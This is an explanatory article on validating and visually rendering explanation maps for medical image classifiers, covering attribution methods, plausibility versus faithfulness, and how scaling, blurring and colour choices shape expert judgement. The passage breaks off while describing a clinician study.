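# Expert Validation and Visual Presentation of Explanation Maps for Medical Image Models

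## Explanation maps and the senses in which one can be validated

An explanation map, also called a saliency map or heatmap, is a picture meant to show how much each part of an image mattered to a classifier's prediction. The classifier might label a stained tissue slide "tumour", identify a subtype of leukaemia from images of white blood cells, or estimate the probability of pneumonia from a chest X-ray. An explanation method assigns an attribution score to each pixel, region or patch, which produces an array of numbers in the shape of the image. Software then rescales the scores, converts them to colours and lays the result half-transparently over the original image. The pathologist, cell biologist or radiologist sees this overlay.

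People want such maps because accuracy measures how often a model is right, but not what it relies on. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, gives the example of models for pneumothorax (air trapped around a lung) that rely on the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition after they have found it. The drain is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. Maps seem to offer a way to catch shortcuts, since an expert can judge whether the coloured areas contain anything medically sensible. Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, describe this use in pathology and a more ambitious one, in which researchers search the maps for tissue patterns not previously linked to the outcome.

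### Where the scores come from

The simplest scores are gradients. In a linear model, a pixel's weight shows how much that pixel counts. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and that function's weights are the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) builds its maps from the absolute value of this gradient, taking the largest value across the colour channels for colour images. A high score marks a pixel where a small change would alter the class score a lot, but the map doesn't show whether the class score would rise or fall.

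A plain gradient can miss the obvious. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable case: a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, so *x* gets no credit, although nothing else lifted the output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input *x′* that stands for the absence of any signal, moves in a straight line to the actual input *x*, and adds up the gradients of the model's output *F* on the way:

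$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + t(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

With a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The integral is therefore 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives *x* a score of 1, the whole change in the output. In general, the scores of all the pixels add up to the difference between the prediction for the image and the prediction for the baseline. The method requires choosing a baseline. A black image is the usual choice for photographs, but empty glass on a stained slide is white, so black would be an odd way to represent the absence of tissue. The choice affects the scores because the formula multiplies by the distance from the baseline. A pixel that already has the baseline's colour scores zero, even if it contributed to the prediction.

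Grad-CAM works deeper inside the network. The last convolutional layer holds a stack of feature maps, small grids that record how strongly each learned pattern is present at each place. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the gradient of the class score *y* over the *Z* cells of each feature map *A<sup>k</sup>*, use that average as the map's weight, add up the weighted maps and set negative totals to zero (the step called ReLU):

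$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

Suppose there are two feature maps with four cells each, and the class is "tumour". The gradients for map 1 are 0.8, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4, which average 0.5. Those for map 2 are −0.6, −0.2, −0.3 and −0.1, which average −0.3.

| Cell | Map 1 | Map 2 | 0.5 × map 1 − 0.3 × map 2 | Grad-CAM score |
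|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Top right | 0 | 3 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top right cell, where the second pattern counted against tumour, ends with the same score as the bottom right cell, where neither pattern was present. Selvaraju and colleagues intended this, since they wanted only the features that raise the class score, but it means a viewer cannot tell evidence against tumour from irrelevant tissue. The map is also coarse, because the grid in the networks they describe is 14 × 14. In an image 224 pixels wide, each score therefore covers a square 16 pixels across. Software then stretches and smooths the grid to the size of the image.

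Layer-wise relevance propagation, as described in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015), divides the prediction score among the pixels. The output neuron starts with a relevance equal to the score, and each neuron passes its relevance back to its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If a neuron has relevance 6 and its two inputs contributed 4 and −1, a total of 3, the inputs receive 6 × 4/3 = 8 and 6 × (−1)/3 = −2. These shares still add up to 6, and the method is defined by this conservation of relevance from each layer to the next, down to the pixels. Positive pixels are evidence for the class and negative pixels are evidence against it. Practitioners choose among several variants because many sharing rules satisfy conservation and the basic rule can produce extremely large shares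 when the total in the denominator approaches zero. *Pixel-Level Explanation of Multiple Instance Learning Models in Biomedical Single Cell Images* (Sadafi, Adonkina and colleagues, 2023) uses three different rules in different parts of one blood-cell model. In its figures, blue means no contribution on a Grad-CAM map but negative contribution on a relevance map, so interpreting either map depends on knowing its colour scale.

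Perturbation methods can work without access to the network's internals. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered portions of the image and recorded how the classifier's output changed. If the probability of tumour is 0.90 for the full image and 0.60 with one square covered, that square scores 0.30. LIME, a popular related method, masks many combinations of regions and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs. These methods come close to the everyday idea of a cause, but their scores can mislead. If an image contains two similar patches of tumour, covering either one may barely change the probability because the other is still visible, so both score near zero. Sundararajan and colleagues also point out that the output may drop simply because an image with a grey square in it is unlike anything in the training data.

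Tissue slides need a further step. A scanner turns the glass slide into a whole-slide image with billions of pixels, too large for a network to process in one go, and software cuts it into thousands of patches. The label usually belongs to the whole slide or the patient, and nobody has marked which patches contain the disease. Training under these conditions is called multiple instance learning. In the classical version the slide is a "bag", the patches are its "instances", and a bag is positive if at least one instance is. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, turn each patch into a short list of numbers *h<sub>k</sub>*, merge the lists into a weighted average *z* for the whole slide, and classify that average:

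$$z = \sum_k a_k h_k, \qquad a_k = \frac{\exp(s_k)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j)}$$

Here *s<sub>k</sub>* is a raw score that a small trainable network computes from the patch. The weights *a<sub>k</sub>* are positive and sum to 1. Three patches with raw scores of 2, 0 and 0 get weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11.

An attention heatmap colours each patch by its attention weight. The model already computes these weights, so the map takes almost no extra computation, and Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues call it the most common kind in this field. But a weight only sets how much a patch contributes to the average, and the classifier that follows may treat the patch as evidence for or against the label. For example, if a linear classifier would score two patches −1 and +3 for tumour on their own, and their weights are 0.6 and 0.4, their contributions are −0.6 and +1.2. The slide is classified as positive,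 even though the hottest patch on the heatmap is evidence against that result. Ilse and colleagues were careful to describe attention as a proxy for patch scores.

Besides using attention, researchers can apply gradients or relevance propagation to the patches, or run the model on one patch at a time and use its prediction as the score. Sadafi and colleagues combine explanations at two levels. They treat a patient's blood smear as a bag of single-cell images, use attention to rank the cells, and use a second method such as Grad-CAM to mark pixels within them.

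### Four questions in one word

The claim that experts have validated an explanation map can mean several things, and evidence for one may provide no support for another.

*Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) defines plausibility as users' assessment of how well an explanation agrees with what they already know about the task. A pathologist will probably find a tumour map plausible if it highlights crowded, irregular nuclei. This judgement depends on prior knowledge, which is sometimes limited. For example, models now predict gene mutations from ordinary stained slides, a task for which pathologists often have no agreed visual markers, as Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues note.

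Localisation concerns the disease, specifically whether the highlighted area coincides with the lesion or structure. Some frameworks treat this as part of plausibility. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), from the US Food and Drug Administration, proposes four criteria (consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness), and its plausibility criterion includes overlap with the known position of a lesion. It seems better to keep the two separate, because they can give different results. A map that colours the tissue around a tumour misses the tumour's outline, but a pathologist who knows how surrounding tissue reacts to cancer may still find it reasonable.

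Faithfulness, which Lago and colleagues call fidelity, is how accurately an explanation represents the process behind the model's prediction. This definition comes from Jacovi and Goldberg's (2020) *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, which is about language processing, but it also applies to explanation maps. They treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model loses something. They also hold that it should not be measured by human judgement, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Human labels are unsuitable too, because an explanation method must also cover wrong predictions, and a faithful map of a wrong prediction may well highlight the wrong part of the image. Consistency, the remaining criterion on the FDA researchers' list,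 requires that a map stay much the same when the image changes slightly, but a map can do this and still be consistently wrong about the model.

An explanation is useful if it helps someone make a decision. *FUTURE-AI* (2021), a set of recommendations for medical imaging, proposes testing this directly by having doctors perform the clinical task using the AI tool with and without explanations. Even a clear improvement in the doctors' performance would not show that the explanations are faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose explanations highlight random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users do better with these explanations because the nicer-looking ones accompany correct answers, even though the highlighted text had no bearing on any prediction.

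An invented case shows how far the answers can diverge. A hospital trains a model to detect tumour on tissue slides. Most of its tumour slides went through an old staining machine that left small deposits of dye, and the model has learned to respond to the dye. A pathologist opens a slide on which a tumour lies right beside such a deposit. The model returns "tumour", which happens to be correct. Three explanation methods could give her three different maps:

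| Coloured area | Plausible? | Localises the tumour? | Faithful? | Helpful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dye only | No | No | Yes | Yes, as a warning about the model |
| The tumour only | Yes | Yes | No | On this slide, perhaps |
| A broad blot over both | Probably | Partly | Roughly | Hardly |

The map on the tumour would pass any visual review, but the method could have produced it by responding to dense, dark nuclei regardless of what the model had learned. When the next slide has dye but no tumour, the model will again return "tumour", and the earlier map will have given the pathologist reason to trust it. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* rates this combination, plausible but unfaithful, as arguably the more worrying one, because inspection cannot distinguish such a map from a faithful one. The map on the dye is hard to interpret for a different reason. Sundararajan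 and colleagues observe that a model's misbehaviour is hard to separate from an attribution method's, so a pathologist who sees colour on a smudge cannot tell which is at fault. A Grad-CAM grid could easily produce the blot if one cell of the grid is wider than the gap between dye and tumour.

### Three things to check a map against

The most familiar reference is the expert annotation, a region that a clinician or biologist draws around a finding. Overlap with this region measures localisation, and it also measures plausibility to the extent that the expert drew what ought to matter. Experts know where the disease is, but their expertise does not tell them what the model used. On the invented slide, scoring the maps against a perfect outline of the tumour would favour the unfaithful map over the faithful one. Sundararajan and colleagues raise a more innocent version of this problem with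 a photograph of a butterfly on a leaf, where a model may use the object's surroundings, outside any box that a person would draw. If experts look at the map without drawing anything first, there is also a risk of confirmation bias, because they may interpret the colours to fit what they expected. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues warn of this wherever nobody has tested the maps.

The model's own response is a second reference, and using it requires no expert. If a highlighted region matters, removing it should change the prediction. In the invented slide, the predicted probability of tumour falls sharply when the dye is erased but stays high when the tumour is erased. This test bears directly on faithfulness, but removing regions can produce unnatural images, as occlusion does, and the test is partly circular if the map was itself made by occlusion. Slide models may avoid some of the problem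 with unnatural images. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues argue that, because these models handle slides of any size, a bag of patches is still an ordinary bag after some patches are removed.

Researchers can also construct the images so that they know in advance where the signal is. Lago and colleagues use synthetic mammograms, in which the lesion's position is known exactly without manual annotation. Another option is to add an artificial marker to the training images of one class. With a synthetic lesion, researchers know where the disease is, but the model could still have relied on something else in the image. If an added marker is the only difference between the classes, an accurate model must have relied on it, so researchers know which part of the image the model used, although the images are less realistic.

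Usefulness has no reference image at all. To measure it, somebody has to watch clinicians make decisions with the map and without it.

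## How attribution scores are turned into a coloured overlay

Before an expert sees attribution scores, software merges their colour channels, may discard their signs, and trims extreme values. It then rescales, blurs, enlarges and colours the scores, and blends the result with the original image. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, call this conversion of scores to colours "surprisingly nuanced" and warn that it can greatly affect a viewer's impression. An expert who validates an overlay is therefore judging the scores and the rendering together.

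### Merging channels and dropping signs

A colour image has a red, a green and a blue value at every pixel, and methods that work on the input directly, such as gradients, give each of the three its own score. A heatmap has room for one. Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, compare four ways of merging the scores *R<sub>1</sub>*, …, *R<sub>C</sub>* of *C* channels:

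$$R_{\text{mean}}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_i R_i,\quad R_{\max}=\max_i R_i,\quad R_{\text{max abs}}=\max_i |R_i|,\quad R_{\ell_2}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{C}\sum_i R_i^2}$$

If a pixel has channel scores of +0.6, −0.5 and −0.1, their mean is 0, so averaging the channels makes the pixel disappear from the map. The maximum and the maximum absolute value are both 0.6, and the ℓ<sub>2</sub> norm is about 0.79, so the pixel looks important under any of these three rules. Flipping all three signs leaves the maximum absolute value and the ℓ<sub>2</sub> norm unchanged, so those two rules lose the direction of the effect.

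It sometimes makes sense to drop the sign of the attribution scores. Smilkov and colleagues point out that the gradient is negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a white ball on a dark background, although the pixels belong to the ball in both cases. Taking absolute values gave them clearer maps for everyday photographs, but they found the sign informative for handwritten digits, which were always white on black. Stained tissue probably falls between these cases, since nuclei are reliably darker than their surroundings but the strength of the stain varies between laboratories.

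Tětková and colleagues measured what the merging rule does, using photographs of barley grains. They trained one small network to detect pink fusarium, a fungal infection, and another to detect skinned grains, which have lost part of their husk. Both networks classified about 96% of the test images correctly. The researchers applied thirteen explanation methods and evaluated the maps against, among other things, an expert's markings and the model's own behaviour. For the first, one of them marked the parts of each grain that indicated the presence or absence of the defect, in 173 fusarium images and 145 skinned ones. The agreement figure below is roughly the chance that a marked pixel outscores an unmarked one. For the second, called pixel-flipping, software replaced the highest-scoring pixels with the image's average value, up to a fifth of the image, and recorded how quickly the predicted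 probability fell. A higher figure means a faster fall. These are the results for plain gradients:

| Defect | Merging rule | Agreement with the markings | Pixel-flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pink fusarium | Mean | 0.731 | 0.697 |
| Pink fusarium | ℓ<sub>2</sub> norm | 0.956 | 0.307 |
| Skinned | Mean | 0.707 | 0.519 |
| Skinned | ℓ<sub>2</sub> norm | 0.897 | 0.548 |

Within each defect, both rows use the same network and gradients. On fusarium, changing only the merging rule made the maps look far more like the expert's markings but made them a far worse guide to the pixels that the prediction depended on. Losing the sign probably explains part of this. A strongly negative pixel inside the marked region ranks last on a signed map and near the top on an unsigned one. The higher rank improves agreement with the expert, but removing that pixel may well raise the predicted probability. On skinned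 grains, agreement rose without this drawback, so the two measures do not always conflict. Some methods also depend less on the merging rule. One variant of layer-wise relevance propagation scored between 0.407 and 0.446 on fusarium pixel-flipping under all four rules.

The researchers also ran pixel-flipping on the expert's markings, treating them as explanation maps. The markings scored 0.499 on skinned grains but only 0.180 on fusarium, where the researchers note that the whole kernel may look unhealthy. The agreement figures are probably too high, since they come from a single annotator who marked only images in which the answer seemed obvious.

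Some methods also multiply each score by the pixel's value, as integrated gradients does when the baseline is black. This makes sense in a linear model, where weight times input is the pixel's contribution to the output. But Smilkov and colleagues show that a black and white edge in the photograph can then appear in the map even if the scores have no edge there. Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019) advise against the multiplication in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* because it artificially enhances the picture. Tissue has many sharp boundaries around nuclei, so a multiplied map could look anatomically precise even when the underlying scores are blurred.

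### Capping and scaling

A few pixels in a gradient map often score far above the rest. If one pixel scores 50 and all the others lie between 0 and 1, dividing by the maximum pushes every other pixel below 0.02. Smilkov and colleagues report that such maps can look almost entirely black, and they cap the scores at the 99th percentile. Singla and colleagues take absolute values, add up the three channels, cap at the 99th percentile, then divide and clip to keep every score between 0 and 1. In an image 224 pixels on a side, about 500 pixels then share the top colour. If the model relied overwhelmingly on a speck of dye a few pixels wide, the capped map would show the speck as no more important than hundreds of other pixels.

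Skipping the cap is also risky. The 2023 textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* warns that outliers can make a scaled map uninformative, with everything seeming about equally important.

Most scaling rules are versions of one formula, which turns a raw score *f* into a display value *s* between a lower bound *ℓ* and an upper bound *u*:

$$s=\min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{f-\ell}{u-\ell}\right)\right)$$

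*Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (2021) describes the two usual ways to scale class activation maps, the family to which Grad-CAM belongs. Max scaling sets the ends of the range at 0 and the map's highest score, while min-max scaling uses the map's lowest and highest scores. The difference matters when scores can be negative. If they run from −2 to +2, a score of zero stays at 0 under max scaling but moves to 0.5 under min-max scaling. On a scale from blue through green to red, min-max scaling therefore shows irrelevant tissue in green, as if it were moderately important.

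Both choices take the upper bound from the image itself, so every map with any positive score reaches full red somewhere. Suppose image A has a highest score of 0.9 and image B a highest score of 0.09:

| Region | A, raw | B, raw | A, own maximum | B, own maximum | A, shared maximum | B, shared maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.045 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
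| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two maps are identical when each is scaled separately. On a shared scale, A still peaks in red, but B is blue throughout. An expert who sees only the separately scaled versions cannot tell that B's scores are ten times weaker.

For this reason, Tětková and colleagues object to scaling each map separately and fix one value for a whole set of maps. They prefer the set's 99th percentile to its maximum, because with the maximum a single extreme map could dim all the others. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) takes both bounds from percentiles over a set of maps, so how a region is displayed depends on its strength relative to regions in other images.

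The clearest measurement of the damage comes from De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*. Their method draws a map of where a network recognises a concept, such as stripes, that the user has defined with example images. To test the scaling, they used a classifier trained on photographs that carried artificial tags, and made maps for 200 images with a given tag and 200 without it. They compared min-max scaling of each map with fixed bounds, which they derived from typical high activations in examples that contain the concept (for *u*) and in examples that do not (for *ℓ*). The results for the two tags that the network had learned reliably are averages over three layers:

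| Tag | Scaling | Overlap with the tag (higher is better) | Error on images with the tag (lower is better) | Mean activation on images without the tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Fixed bounds | 0.425 | 0.045 | 0.0028 |
| C | Per image | 0.400 | 0.042 | 0.4406 |
| T | Fixed bounds | 0.446 | 0.043 | 0.0012 |
| T | Per image | 0.414 | 0.045 | 0.2668 |

The two kinds of scaling performed about equally well on images that contained the tag, but per-image scaling raised the average display value more than a hundredfold on images without it. These were concept maps of photographs, so the size of the effect may not carry over to Grad-CAM on tissue, but the arithmetic that causes it applies to any map. Reviewers who see only diseased images would miss the problem.

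Scaling may also contribute to false positives on slides. *DTFD-MIL* (2022) scales each slide's attention weights to the slide's own minimum and maximum, and reports that heatmaps of tumour-free slides always contained strong false positive regions. This scaling gives at least one patch the maximum value, even on a slide without tumour. Most of the false regions disappeared when the researchers coloured the patches by estimated tumour probability. Probabilities already have a fixed range, so the improvement may be due partly to the better score and partly to the scale.

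Shared scales also have problems. *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) found that Grad-CAM maps go dark when the network's output gets close to 1, because the gradients vanish. On a shared scale, a faint map could therefore belong to one of the model's most confident predictions. Attention weights add up to 1 over the slide, so an average patch has a weight of 0.001 on a slide with 1,000 patches and 0.0001 on a slide with 10,000. Comparing raw weights between slides would make large specimens look pale, although multiplying each weight by the number of patches would correct for this. Whatever the scale, printing the raw values on the colour bar would let a reader notice a map like B.

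### Ranking patches

Many slide heatmaps replace attention scores with their ranks. *Data Efficient and Weakly Supervised Computational Pathology on Whole Slide Images* (2020), which introduced a slide model called CLAM, converts the scores into percentiles before colouring them. *Deep Learning-based Computational Pathology Predicts Origins for Cancers of Unknown Primary* (2020) also ranks each patch, using a reference distribution from the same slide. Ranking prevents one very large score from pushing all the other patches into the darkest blue, but it discards the size of the differences between scores.

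Imagine two small slides with ten patches each. On slide A the model weights all patches almost equally, and on slide B it relies on one patch for most of its average:

| Patch | Weight on A | Weight on B | Percentile on both | Min-max on A | Min-max on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 0.1009 | 0.820 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Second | 0.1007 | 0.024 | 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Fifth | 0.1001 | 0.021 | 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.01 |
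| Lowest | 0.0991 | 0.016 | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The highest-weighted patch on slide A has less than 2% more weight than the lowest-weighted one, while the highest-weighted patch on slide B has 34 times the weight of the second-highest. Percentile colouring gives both slides the same set of colours. Min-max scaling shows that B depends on a single patch, but it also stretches the trivial differences on A over the full range from blue to red.

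Under percentile colouring, the top-scoring tenth of patches is always red, so a slide with 10,000 patches always has 1,000 red ones. If a small metastasis covers 50 patches and the model ranks all 50 first, 950 patches of other tissue are still red. A pathologist could easily take them for false alarms, or look for a reason the model scored them highly. The CLAM paper cautions that attention scores are relative and that readers should not expect the heatmap to be a pixel-perfect outline of the tumour.

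### Blurring, cutting off and enlarging

The word "smoothing" covers two operations. Smilkov and colleagues add random noise to the image, compute a map *M* for each noisy copy, and average the *n* maps:

$$\hat{M}(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M(x+\varepsilon_k),\qquad \varepsilon_k\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

This operation queries the model again each time, and the result describes the model's average sensitivity around the image. The other operation blurs a finished map without querying the model again. A typical small blur sets each patch to the sum of a quarter of its own value, an eighth of each side neighbour's and a sixteenth of each corner neighbour's. If a single patch scores 1 and everything around it scores 0, the blurred values are 0.25 in the centre, 0.125 at the sides and 0.0625 at the corners. After rescaling, they become 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The single high-scoring patch now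 appears as a nine-patch area that fades towards its edges, which looks more like a lesion.

*Breast Cancer Recurrence Risk Prediction Based on Multiple Instance Learning* (2025) used this kind of blur for its CLAM heatmaps, but interpolated the patch weights into a continuous heatmap for another model. Readers comparing the two sets of figures might conclude that one model uses larger or more coherent areas of tissue, when the difference could come from the software. *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026) scaled its weights linearly within each slide, removed patches without tissue and applied no other processing. This matters because the paper presents its heatmaps as more contiguous than a competitor's, and a blur would have made any heatmap more contiguous.

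Enlarging has a similar effect. If two neighbouring squares of a Grad-CAM grid score 1.0 and 0.2, interpolation shows 0.6 halfway between their centres, a value that the explanation method never computed. It also places the hottest point in the middle of a square, wherever in that square the relevant structure lies. If a nucleus happens to be there, the map will seem to mark it specifically. De Santis and colleagues switched the blurring off when they compared scalings, so the squares and the true resolution remain visible.

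On slides, overlapping patches can make a map look more detailed than it is. The cancer-origin study overlapped its 256 × 256 pixel patches by up to 90%, which places scores as little as about 26 pixels apart, and averaged the scores where patches overlapped. Each score still describes a full patch containing many cells.

Cut-offs hide weak scores. *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* (2023) sets scores below the 80th percentile to the bottom of the scale and scores above the 99th to the top. The picture looks clean, but about a fifth of the image always stands out, whether the scores are concentrated in one place or spread evenly. A viewer may infer that the model ignored the other four fifths, even though those pixels could have contributed more in total than the visible ones.

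*Deep learning finds convergent melanocytic morphology despite noisy archival slides* (Tada, Gaskins and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these operations. The researchers trained networks to detect increased numbers of melanocytes, the pigment cells from which melanoma develops, in small tiles of skin tissue. The labels came from antibody stains on neighbouring sections. They trained one network on stains that colour the cell body (MelanA and a related stain) and another on a stain that colours the nucleus (SOX10). They computed maps with integrated gradients and with Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with a finer gradient map, and used the Guided Grad-CAM maps in their main figures because they were "more visually distinct". They also averaged the maps over all convolutional layers, used five noisy copies of each tile, normalised the scores and blurred the joins between tiles.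 Their single-tile overlays colour only scores above 0.2, and their larger views are grey wherever the model's confidence was below 0.9.

The researchers disclosed all this, but someone who looks only at the figures could draw several wrong conclusions. They might think that nothing in the grey areas influenced the model, although the display simply hides those areas. The seamless view might lead them to think that the network processed a large area at once, when it processed one tile at a time. Above all, they might mistake crispness for accuracy. In the grain study, the crisper method, Guided Grad-CAM, did no better than integrated gradients. With mean merging, it scored 0.079 against 0.741 on pixel-flipping for fusarium, and 0.484 against 0.495 for skinned grains. That study used different networks and images, so its results don't show that integrated gradients would have been the better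 choice for skin. They do show that a method can be far less faithful than an alternative, and that comparing how distinct the pictures look wouldn't reveal this. Alber (2019), in *Software and application patterns for explanation methods*, notes the suspicion that confirmation bias affects experts who choose a method's settings by eye, and the same worry applies to choosing the method.

The choice also matters for the study's main finding, that the two networks' maps both highlight nuclei and their immediate surroundings. Across the test set, the overlap between the highlighted regions averaged 0.565 on a scale from 0 to 1. Mismatched pairs of tiles, used for comparison, had an overlap of 0. But a mapping method that only traced the dark edges in each tile would also produce high overlap within a tile and very little between unrelated ones. The comparison therefore cannot show whether the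 overlap arises because the networks rely on the same features or because the mapping method tends to highlight the same regions whatever the network.

### Sharp edges from outside the model

LIME divides an image into segments before it queries the classifier, so the segmentation determines the outlines in the overlay. It then masks whole segments, which gives each segment one score and one flat colour. Tětková and colleagues show two LIME maps of the same grain and the same network that differ only because the image was segmented differently.

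Graziani, Palatnik de Sousa and colleagues (2021), in *Sharpening Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations for Histopathology*, made use of this dependence. For a classifier of breast cancer patches, they used the outlines of nuclei as segments and divided the background into nine squares. The outlines came from existing annotations or from a separate network trained to find nuclei. The resulting maps show crisply coloured nuclei, and three of five experts in digital pathology found them easier to understand than Grad-CAM or ordinary LIME.

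All of the sharpness comes from the outlines, so it doesn't show that the classifier has learned to recognise the borders of nuclei. The map would have the same borders if the classifier responded to a blurry patch of purple. The study's evidence concerns the colour inside each outline, which comes from the classifier. Cancerous nuclei had an average weight of +0.022, compared with −0.018 for the background squares, and their weights were significantly higher than those of other types of nuclei. With an untrained network the weights fell almost to zero, so they depend on what the network has learned. A viewer would notice that difference only if both maps used the same scale. If the untrained network's map were scaled to its own maximum, it would be just as crisp and nearly as vivid.

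The colours were not very stable either. Graziani and colleagues reran the method with different random seeds and compared the rankings of the segments, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.18 for the nuclei version and 0.015 for ordinary LIME. The strongest segments were more consistent than the rest. Still, a pathologist who discusses why one nucleus is darker than another in one such map may be interpreting random variation between runs.

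### Colour and opacity

A colour map assigns a colour to each display value. Sequential colour maps run from weak to strong, for example from pale to dark. Diverging colour maps run from one strong colour through a neutral middle to another strong colour, which suits signed scores if zero sits exactly in the middle. Rainbow scales such as "Jet", which runs from blue through green and yellow to red, don't get steadily lighter or darker, so some equal steps in score look larger than others. Alber compares several ways of displaying the same explanation, including grey maps of absolute values, signed heatmaps, masks that hide the least important areas and blends with the image, and observes that each emphasises some properties and hides others.

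When the type of colour map does not match the scores, the same colours can be described inconsistently. In *Predicting Lymph Node Metastasis Status from Primary Muscle-Invasive Bladder Cancer Histology Slides*, Zheng, Jian and colleagues (2023) trained an attention model to predict from slides of the bladder tumour whether the cancer had reached the lymph nodes. They scaled the attention scores to between 0 and 1 and applied a diverging colour map. Their methods section describes red as high attention, or "positive evidence", and blue as low attention, or "negative evidence", but a figure caption describes the same colours as strong and weak contributions.

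The caption is more accurate than the legend, because attention weights have no sign. On slides from patients with affected lymph nodes, the heatmaps were hottest in the tissue around the tumour. A pathologist going by the legend could read a blue tumour as evidence against metastasis, when the model had only given it little weight. The neutral colour in the middle is also misleading, because a scaled weight of 0.5 does not separate evidence for metastasis from evidence against it.

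Zheng and colleagues also checked the pattern without relying on colours. A pathologist who did not know the patients' status classified the 15 highest-scoring patches from each of 100 slides. Connective tissue dominated 336 of the 750 patches from patients with metastasis and 16 of the 750 from patients without. Tumour cells dominated 45 and 654, respectively. This is good evidence that the model weights different tissue in the two groups. The researchers would have needed signed contributions to find out whether a particular patch pushed the prediction up or down.

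Readers who move between papers also have to relearn the colours each time. In these five overlays, red has five meanings:

| Overlay | Meaning of red |
|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, bladder slides | High attention |
| Graziani and colleagues, nuclei | Evidence against the predicted class |
| Tětková and colleagues, grains | Negative score |
| Tada and colleagues, map of one network | Weak score, just above the cut-off |
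| Tada and colleagues, comparison of two networks | High score from the SOX10 network only |

The final operation blends the heatmap with the image. For each pixel and each colour channel, the displayed value *D* is a weighted average of the heatmap colour *H* and the original image *I*, where *α* is the opacity of the heatmap:

$$D=\alpha H+(1-\alpha)I$$

Suppose a nucleus is purple, with red, green and blue values of (90, 60, 140), and the tissue beside it is pink, with values of (230, 170, 200). Both have the same low score, which the colour map shows as pure blue (0, 0, 255). At an opacity *α* of 0.5, the nucleus becomes (45, 30, 198) and the pink tissue becomes (115, 85, 228). The two colours are still visibly different, and a viewer may take this for a difference in importance. The blend also halves the contrast between the nucleus and its surroundings, from 140 to 70 in the red channel,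 and a pathologist needs that contrast to judge the tissue. Wherever the overlay has a uniform colour, the original contrast is multiplied by 1 − *α*.

Zheng and colleagues give a "transparency value" of 0.6, which is ambiguous. The heatmap supplies 60% of each pixel if this value is the opacity *α*, as in many plotting programs, but 40% if it is transparency in the ordinary sense. Making the opacity rise with the score avoids tinting unimportant tissue, but it also makes weak scores nearly invisible, which in effect adds another cut-off. Tada and colleagues print some of their maps beside the tissue image instead of over it. This leaves the stain's colours unchanged, but the viewer has to match the two pictures by eye.

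## How colour and level of detail change what viewers conclude

A different rendering does not necessarily change a viewer's judgement. Testing whether it does requires an experiment in which people see the same model output displayed in different ways. Only a few of these experiments have involved clinicians. The rest recruited students or online workers, usually to judge everyday photographs, so their results may not apply to clinicians who read medical images.

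### The model's verdict in colour or in words

Famiglini, Campagner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence-based XAI*, tested an idea from a doctor in one of their earlier studies. A conventional red-blue map uses the same colours whatever the model predicts, because red only means "important". The doctor suggested colouring the map by the predicted class, so that viewers could see the prediction at a glance. In the researchers' maps, red stands for a fracture and blue for no fracture, and a stronger colour marks a more important pixel.

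Eight spine surgeons and eight radiologists specialising in bones and joints each diagnosed 18 cropped X-rays of vertebrae. They had the model's answer and a Grad-CAM map from the start, and could move a slider to uncover the map or the X-ray beneath it. One group saw conventional colours and the other saw class colours. The clinicians also rated their confidence, the difficulty of the case and the usefulness of the map, each on a scale of 1 to 4.

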